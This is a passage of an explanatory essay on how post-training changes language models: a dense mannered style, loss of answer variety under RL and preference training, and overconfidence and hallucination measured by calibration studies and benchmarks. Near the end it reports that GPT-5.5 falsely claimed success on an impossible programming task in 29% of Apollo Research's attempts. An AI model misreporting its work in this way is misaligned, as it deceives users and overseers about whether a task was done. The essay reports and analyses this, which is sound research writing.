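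Kernion's argument depends on models having a much larger working memory than people, and independent evidence supports a difference of this kind. Clark and colleagues cite experiments in which language models predicted people's reading behaviour better when researchers restricted the models' memory. Larger models also often match human reading times less well than smaller ones. So as the models that read Claude's explanations get stronger, they may become worse stand-ins for a human reader, even if they understand the text perfectly.

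This account explains some things that length pressure doesn't. A model reader has seen the jargon of every technical field, so the writer loses nothing by borrowing from all of them, as Deng noticed. The reader can also understand a strange metaphor from context and follow a long reply full of dense sentences, which is what Opus 5 wrote.

But the lack of a penalty for metaphors doesn't explain why Claude began to use them. If the second model fixes the bug equally well after a plain explanation, both explanations earn the same reward, and Claude could just as well have kept to plain English. The cause could be chance, as in the small Qwen model's runs without a length penalty, or a grading model that scores such prose higher. Neither possibility has been tested on Claudish.

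Kernion's account is worth taking seriously because Kernion is in a position to know what Anthropic trained its models on, and because admitting that several of them wrote badly doesn't make Anthropic look good. But the account came without data, and outsiders can't check how much of this training there was or what happened when Anthropic changed it. An insider can also be wrong about which of many simultaneous changes caused a habit. Anthropic has published nothing about Claudish comparable to OpenAI's goblin audit.

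The training that Kernion blames seems to have come too late to explain the whole problem. Druck found that Claude's score for mannered prose had risen by 19% since Opus 4. Opus 5 scored about 2.5 times the human level, so Opus 4 must already have scored about 2.1 times that level. Most of the excess was there before Opus 4.6, the model that Kernion remembers as a good writer. Druck's texts were web articles, not replies to programmers, so they may not show the worst of the change. Even so, Claude's frequent use of figures of speech seems to predate the training, which may have made an existing mannerism denser.

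The account also doesn't cover other companies' models. Kernion was talking about Claude, but Clark and colleagues found the same features in GPT-5.6, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The developers of those models may have used similar training, or the models may have picked up the style from each other.

### Copying the style

Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, a process called distillation. The new model learns to solve problems in the same way and also copies the wording. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) says that even models mildly distilled from Claude, such as Kimi K3, sound like it. This is an impression: cmart gives no measurements and assumes that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers.

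Copying can explain how Claudish spreads, but some model had to write that way first. Within one company, copying could also pass the style from each model to the next, as happened with the goblins, and the style could grow stronger if the rewards keep favouring it.

Copying might also explain Clark and colleagues' best evidence about training stages. They compared only the finished versions of Olmo 3, and the reasoning version had learned from long machine-written solutions before it had any RL. Its unusual wording may have come from those solutions rather than from a reward for correct answers. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo's training data, so researchers could measure how much each stage added by counting rare word pairs and nouns used as verbs in the solutions, and then in the model's writing before and after RL.

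cmart also considers whether people simply like the style. Raters might have chosen the punchier of two sentences millions of times, and RLHF would then have moved Claude toward their taste. The post doubts this, because authors have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with anything like Claude's voice. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a reader has to live with a book's style for hours, while a rater only compares two short answers. Human preference could well have contributed to the short, punchy sentences that cmart describes. It is less likely to have produced replies that readers can't follow.

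Anthropic's public writing is conversational and easy to read, as cmart points out, so Claude didn't get its dense style from there. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally, so cmart concludes that the style must be at least partly deliberate. If Kernion is right, the style was a side effect that Anthropic has been trying to reduce.

### Is density the price of better code?

Some people think that training models for code made their writing worse. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, quotes Jared Friedman of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who calls the decline a structural issue and says that the reward signals that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". Friedman was inviting founders to build models that write better, and gave no evidence for the claim. "Flatten" also describes Claudish poorly, because Claudish has too much style.

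Opus 5.5 is a problem for the strong version of this view because it improved on Opus 5 in both coding and readability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as a major step up from Opus 5 and leads with its coding. When Anthropic asked it to cut the loading times of a web app, it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. Opus 5.5 also used fewer of the features that make reading difficult, and Druck found its choice of words closer to that of human writers.

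Kernion's version of the trade-off is weaker and fits this better. Rewards can favour explanations that models understand or ones that people understand. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward plain, concise explanations to compensate. Kernion thinks Opus 5.5 has a better balance than any model since Opus 4.6, but does not say it writes better than Opus 4.6.

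## Why do trained models keep giving the same kinds of answer?

Unlike Claudish, which is visible in a single reply, sameness only shows when someone makes the same request many times. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two identical answers have a similarity score of 1.

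When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, so they are only a guide to the scale. With a sampling method designed to produce more variety, 61% of cases were still above 0.8.

Different models' answers also resembled one another, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models gave 1,250 answers that fell into two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

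The study has no human comparison. If 1,250 people wrote a metaphor about time, many would probably choose a river. The study therefore shows that models repeat themselves and one another, but not how much more they do so than people would. Researchers also need to test the models' base versions to find out whether post-training causes the repetition.

### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. Their 15 tasks ranged from school mathematics to story writing. This is how the variety in meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

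| Version | SFT | Preference training | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (RL straight from the base model) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety in SFT, where its 2.3 million examples came from only two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and then trained on answers from several GPT models, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The breadth of the examples therefore seems to matter, although the two sets of examples also differed in other ways.

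The RL-Zero models are evidence against RL alone causing the loss of variety, because they kept almost all of theirs. But they also improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school problems where Think solved 93%. RL can also sharply reduce variety on particular tasks. On those same problems, the RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety.

Variety fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, Think tended to tell much the same story in different words. It scored 0.80 for varied wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but the average distance in meaning between its stories was 0.20, compared with 0.54.

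In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3's score for variety in poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the text they should match.

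Sometimes a model keeps giving the same kinds of answer because it imitates its training examples well. Many models, for instance, often name their characters Elara or Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### The solution of the RL objective

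RL didn't do most of the damage in Olmo, but the standard objective can destroy variety, and a short derivation shows when. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the KL penalty, as before. Written out in full, the solution given earlier is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

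Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π\*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the derivation in this form.

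Suppose a model starts a story with one of three openings, at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reward model scores the first 0.1 higher than the others. The best solution depends heavily on β:

| Opening | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.1 higher) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Second | 30% | 16% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Third | 20% | 11% | 5% | 0.3% |

With β at 0.05, the lead multiplies the first opening's weight by e², or about 7.4. Lowering β to 0.02 raises the factor to e⁵, or about 148, even though the score and people's opinions of the openings haven't changed.

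A score gap of 0.1 may not reflect a difference in quality. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set. When people thought the answers were about equally good, reward models' scores agreed less well with the human ratings. RL can therefore make a model almost certain to choose one answer over another because of an arbitrary difference in score.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this solution that even a model that solved the training problem perfectly would collapse. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

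The KL penalty in the same formula prevents collapse only in a formal sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the best solution never gives zero probability to an answer the starting model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But an answer with one chance in 10⁴³ also has a nonzero probability, and nobody will ever see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also consider the case where all correct answers get the same reward, as is normal in RLVR. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities don't change, whatever β is. If a model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time and by a rare one 5% of the time, perfect RL removes the wrong answers and leaves the methods at 92% and 8%.

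To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick a random whole number, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred, but a few settled on 2. The formula can't explain those few, because the best solution never reverses a preference between equally rewarded answers, so the course of training must also have affected the result.

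The proposed remedy gives good but rare answers a bonus, sized so that all good answers are equally likely in the best solution. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs came close to an even split. On open-ended chat requests, a small Qwen model averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with the better version of the bonus, compared with 4.0 with a standard RL method, but its answers were no further apart in meaning.

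### Covering a distribution or seeking its peaks

Some researchers blame the type of divergence used in training. KL divergence isn't symmetrical, so forward and reverse KL penalize different errors. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model almost never gives an answer that is common in the target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model often gives an answer that is rare in the target. Leaving out some of the target's answers increases reverse KL much less.

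Suppose the target is 49.5% river metaphors, 49.5% weaver metaphors and 1% nonsense, and neither of two models can match it exactly:

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98% rivers, 1% weavers, 1% nonsense | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| One third of each | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that covers everything, including nonsense, while reverse KL is lower for the model that nearly always writes about rivers. Lambert explains that SFT minimises forward KL and RL minimises reverse KL, the form used in the derivation above, where the trained model comes first. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL and proposes a training method closer to forward KL.

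GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target, and a large language model is flexible enough to come close. They think the target matters more. The rewards, the starting model and β together determine that target. In their experiments, replacing the usual penalty with a forward KL penalty didn't prevent collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports the other side, arguing that when a model can't represent the ideal solution, lowering β pushes it toward a few correct outputs.

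The Olmo results favour the explanation that models lose variety because their training examples are narrow. SFT minimises forward KL, which is supposed to preserve variety, yet it removed 62% of the variety in the Think version. Even if a model learns to cover all of its training examples, its answers will be narrow if the examples are.

### When common answers get bigger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find a cause in expected reward itself, before any penalty comes in. They consider a model that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the steepest increase in average reward. For outcomes i and j,

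$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Because p multiplies a, a common outcome gets a bigger push than an equally good rare one.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer by one method 50% of the time and by another 30% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both methods have an advantage of 0.2 over the average. The first method gets an update of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens even though they are equally good. A wider gap grows faster, but this is offset by the advantages shrinking as wrong answers become rarer.

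This could explain the runs that settled on 2. If 2 happened to get ahead early, the loop would have made the lead permanent. Clark and colleagues' small model also settled at random on long or short wording when both earned the same reward.

With a KL penalty, the objective has the single best solution derived above, which keeps the starting ratio between equally good answers. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularization. Developers often leave the penalty out, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. But RL reduced Olmo's variety only a little on average, so the loop may be slow in ordinary training.

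The proposed correction divides each reward by the share of rollouts that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 rollouts reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the first group and 4 for the second. In theory, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward. On a grid with four equally rewarding regions, the usual method ended up in one region, while the corrected method covered all four and ended about a ninth as far from the ideal distribution. With 16 regions, the correction reduced that distance by only 29%. It is obvious on a grid when two rollouts have reached the same outcome, but for stories someone has to decide what counts as the same.

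### Raters prefer familiar text

None of this explains why the winning answer is so often a cliché. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer text that is familiar and easy to predict, even when it is no better. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

plus noise. Here u is how good the answer really is, and π_ref is a base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is positive, typical answers get extra reward.

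To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Some of this "bias" could be good judgment, because the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

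With this reward, the best solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the three openings are equally good, only the first factor matters. With γ at 2, the shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ at 5, the first opening gets 92%. The bias breaks ties in favour of whatever was already most common. (The estimates of α can't simply go into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to averages per token and the formula uses whole answers.)

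Typicality bias may also help explain why models from rival companies give similar answers. Their base models learn from much the same web text, so they probably tend toward many of the same answers, and raters strengthen that tendency in each model. Jiang and colleagues mention another possibility, that companies train on text from one another's models.

The bias should make wording more ordinary, so it is a poor explanation for verbal tics like "delve" or for Claudish. It fits sameness better, because people often write "time is a river", and the model has lost the other things they write.

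### Asking for five answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Their prompt, called Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They reason that a model that favors typical replies will answer "tell me a joke" with one stereotyped joke, but will answer a request for a distribution with a range of jokes.

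As an example, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, three stories in a row continued "Elara vanished" and described her side of the bed as cold. With Verbalized Sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much measured variety as an ordinary prompt. People rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), giving 1.83 with the ordinary prompt and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little for jokes. They helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90 for the ordinary prompt, 2.07 for a plain list and 2.39 for Verbalized Sampling.

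After preference training, Tülu 3's poems kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling, but about a quarter with ordinary prompts. Much of the variety that seemed lost was therefore still in the weights. Similarly, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the distribution correctly.

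### Do users want variety?

One could reasonably object that an assistant should be predictable, since most people ask a question once and want the best answer rather than a random sample of answers from the web.

For questions with one right answer, the objection is largely correct. Olmo's base model solved grade-school problems in 56% of its attempts, compared with 93% for Think, so some of its variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was error by comparing only the correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct solutions. The share was 38% on a second programming test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

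Even in mathematics, a model whose answers vary less gains less from repeated attempts. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on the grade-school problems by 24% and Think's by 0.4%. Think had less room to improve, and its 16 answers were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, choosing the most common answer made every model worse.

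The objection is weaker for open-ended requests, though a single user may still get a better answer. A judge model preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Similar answers hurt people who want ten different ideas and everyone who reads the results. Jiang and colleagues classed about 15% of the open-ended requests in their collection as brainstorming. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual stories' ratings but made the stories more alike. Each writer could be satisfied without noticing that the others had written something similar.

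Repeating one answer is a bigger problem on questions about values, because the model may give millions of people only one side of a real disagreement. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the Think model's answers were 78% less varied than the base model's. The measure doesn't show which opinions disappeared.

### When the default is hard to override

A narrow default does little harm if users can change it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it switches when the user turns out to be vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also damages a model's ability to switch. They use "default collapse" to mean a model's concentration on one perspective in ordinary use, and "steerability" to mean its ability to adopt another perspective on request.

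Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of one of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each side with SFT, and also tried RLHF on Llama and direct preference optimization on GPT-4.1 mini.

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, including on work and family questions, which the training had left out. As training continued, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. In the final Llama models, steerability was close to zero. A weaker KL penalty made this loss of steerability worse.

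When asked which option matched a described perspective, the models failed on most of the questions where steering also failed, so most of the steering failures were not learned refusals. A little training on this matching task raised both matching and steerability from near zero to over 90% in Llama, while the model largely kept its trained default. Some of this recovery may come from the two tasks having almost the same prompts. Some models that failed the multiple-choice test could still argue for the other side in their own words, at least until training went further.

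The experiment exaggerates what happens to a commercial model, because companies don't train assistants only on one side of one question. It does show that giving a narrow range of answers by default is a separate problem from being unable to give others, and that developers can fix the inability without changing the default.

Dierking and colleagues also tried to prevent the narrow default. In their method, the developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes the model when its answers depart from that mix. In two early tests with a small Llama model, RL pushed the answers toward one side of a rewarded cultural difference, while the penalty moved the answers on a second difference closer to the chosen mix.

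## Why do trained models sound surer than they should?

If someone asks a model ten times for a stranger's date of birth and gets ten different dates, the disagreement is a warning that the model may be guessing. A model whose answers have lost their variety may give the same date every time, which removes the warning without making the date any more likely to be right.

### Measuring overconfidence

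A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 70% confident, for example, about 70% of its answers should be correct. Here are 100 answers from an imaginary model:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 points |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

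$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is a group of answers with similar confidence, N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of those in the group that are correct, and conf is the group's average confidence. The imaginary model's ECE is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% has an ECE of zero, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model that always reports 60% gets 0.24, while a model that reports 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones gets 0, the best possible score.

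"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer, the figure it gives when someone asks how sure it is, or the tone of its prose, and these can differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The spread suggests that no date had a high probability, yet each reply was just a date, with no sign of doubt.

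### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched well before RL and much less well afterwards.

Newer open models show the same change. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The averages over the six were:

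| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, with the base model's prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, in chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

The size of the effect varied widely. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while the smallest Gemma's rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

The researchers also showed each model the four options one at a time and asked for its confidence in each as a percentage. In chat format, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for the base models. The post-trained models were not far from the 0.75 that a model would get by claiming complete certainty about every option, since only one in four is correct. But the base models did badly too, so post-training seems to have worsened an existing weakness in stated confidence.

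Trained models sound too sure partly because they are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. When researchers placed an answer in the model's turn of the conversation, the model reported confidence that was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher than when the same answer came from the user, depending on how they measured confidence. A model that was just agreeing with users would be more confident in the user's answers. Users can counter this effect by pasting a model's answer back as their own before asking how likely it is to be right.

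Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at questions without listed options. They asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training multiplied these confident errors by 10 to 35. The ratios are so large partly because base models rarely reach 95% at all. The same data also show how often a model was right when it did:

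| Model | Base: answers at 95% or more | Correct | Post-trained: answers at 95% or more | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% |

When a base model gave an answer a 95% probability, the answer was right about 95% of the time, but some of the post-trained models were wrong on about a quarter of the answers they gave that probability.

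The post-trained models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate on these questions, but that explains little of the increase in confident wrong answers. After post-training, Qwen3-8B gave 14% more wrong answers overall but 35 times as many confident wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to changes in the weights rather than the chat format, but their figures suggest that both matter. Removing the chat format eliminated between 47% and 83% of the confident errors in three models, though the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions.

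Asking again didn't expose most of these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, about two-thirds of the confident errors kept coming back as the same false name or fact. One method treats disagreement between answers as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it worked reasonably well on base models, scoring 0.78, but scored only 0.51 on post-trained models.

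### Why predicting text favours honest probabilities

The pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as with the two spellings of "definitely". If the text gives an answer a fraction p of the time and the model assigns it a probability q, the slope of the average loss L is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

so training lowers q when it is too high and raises it when it is too low.

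Kalai and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole texts. They take all the texts that a model gives more than a certain probability, and imagine scaling those probabilities up or down together. If this scaling would lower the loss, training has not yet minimized it. They show that the slope of the loss under this scaling equals the model's calibration error at that cut-off. A model flexible enough to make the adjustment should therefore end up with a small calibration error.

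A base model can be calibrated in this way and still give false answers. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so the model can learn it only from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When asked about an unfamiliar person, the model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, which accurately reflects its uncertainty, but then output just one of them.

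### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

In most tests, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher.

RL with the same grading has the same effect. Suppose a model answers one question 16 times, and 4 answers are right, 8 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know". The rule DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gives each right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each of the other 12 about −0.6. Training therefore discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as stating something false. A guess at least has a chance of being right, so training reinforces guessing.

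Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in advance. An instruction would set a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. They want established benchmarks to adopt this, because a few specialised tests of hallucination won't change what developers aim for. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

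The argument about guessing explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why the probability of its answer rises to 95%. The same reward can cause that too. If the available evidence gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%, a model that picks them in those proportions is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always picks A is right in 60%. The same sharpening that makes answers uniform therefore increases the reward, which is highest when A has all the probability, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

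If the type of loss is responsible, SFT should harm calibration less than RL or preference training, because it uses the same loss as pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this with three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated than the one that also had direct preference optimization. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts with a Qwen3 model that had already been through RL. SFT on a mixture of tasks, including judging its own answers, brought its average ECE to 0.034, while more RL on the same data resulted in an ECE of 0.135.

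The loss can't fully explain this overconfidence, though. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models were calibrated when they answered mathematical questions immediately but not when they reasoned step by step first. One likely reason is that the working in a long solution determines the final answer before the model states it, so the answer looks almost certain even if an earlier step was wrong.

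Training also teaches models to sound confident. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and reward models learn this preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a similar finding by Leng and others that reward models often favour high-confidence answers whether or not they are right.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds on Kalai and colleagues' argument and asks developers to measure calibration alongside accuracy. This goes further than giving credit for "I don't know", because a model could learn to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50% and still present its 55% and 99% answers in the same way.

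### Models that know more and also get more wrong

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an early case of a stronger model making more false claims. OpenAI's 2025 system card reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 made more correct claims than its predecessor, o1, but also more false ones, because it made more claims overall. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites the system card as part of the evidence that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more, especially when training rewards only correctness.

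GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of about 86%. This means that when it failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time, instead of a partial answer or none.

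The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | original | 46 | 20 | 35 |
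| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 was right only slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions, because it attempted nearly every question while Gemini more often declined to answer. GPT-5.5 also sometimes misreported its own work. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an impossible programming task, it falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

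The newer models' results come from *Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models could answer, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero.

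Not every new model has improved in this way. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%. In November 2026, *Artificial Analysis' OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

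Developers' own figures can look very different from those of Artificial Analysis. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% the same day. OpenAI used its own measure, so these numbers don't contradict Artificial Analysis's much higher ones, but a hallucination rate is nearly meaningless without its definition.

A model could avoid all hallucination by refusing every question, so a low hallucination rate alone is no achievement. Gemini 4 Carbon is a better test of whether ability requires overconfidence, because it scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's overall index of ability, one point above Claude Opus 5.5, and rarely gave wrong answers on the knowledge test. A leading model can evidently decline a large share of the questions it would get wrong. Google hasn't explained how it achieved this, and nobody outside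 the company can compare Carbon with its base model.

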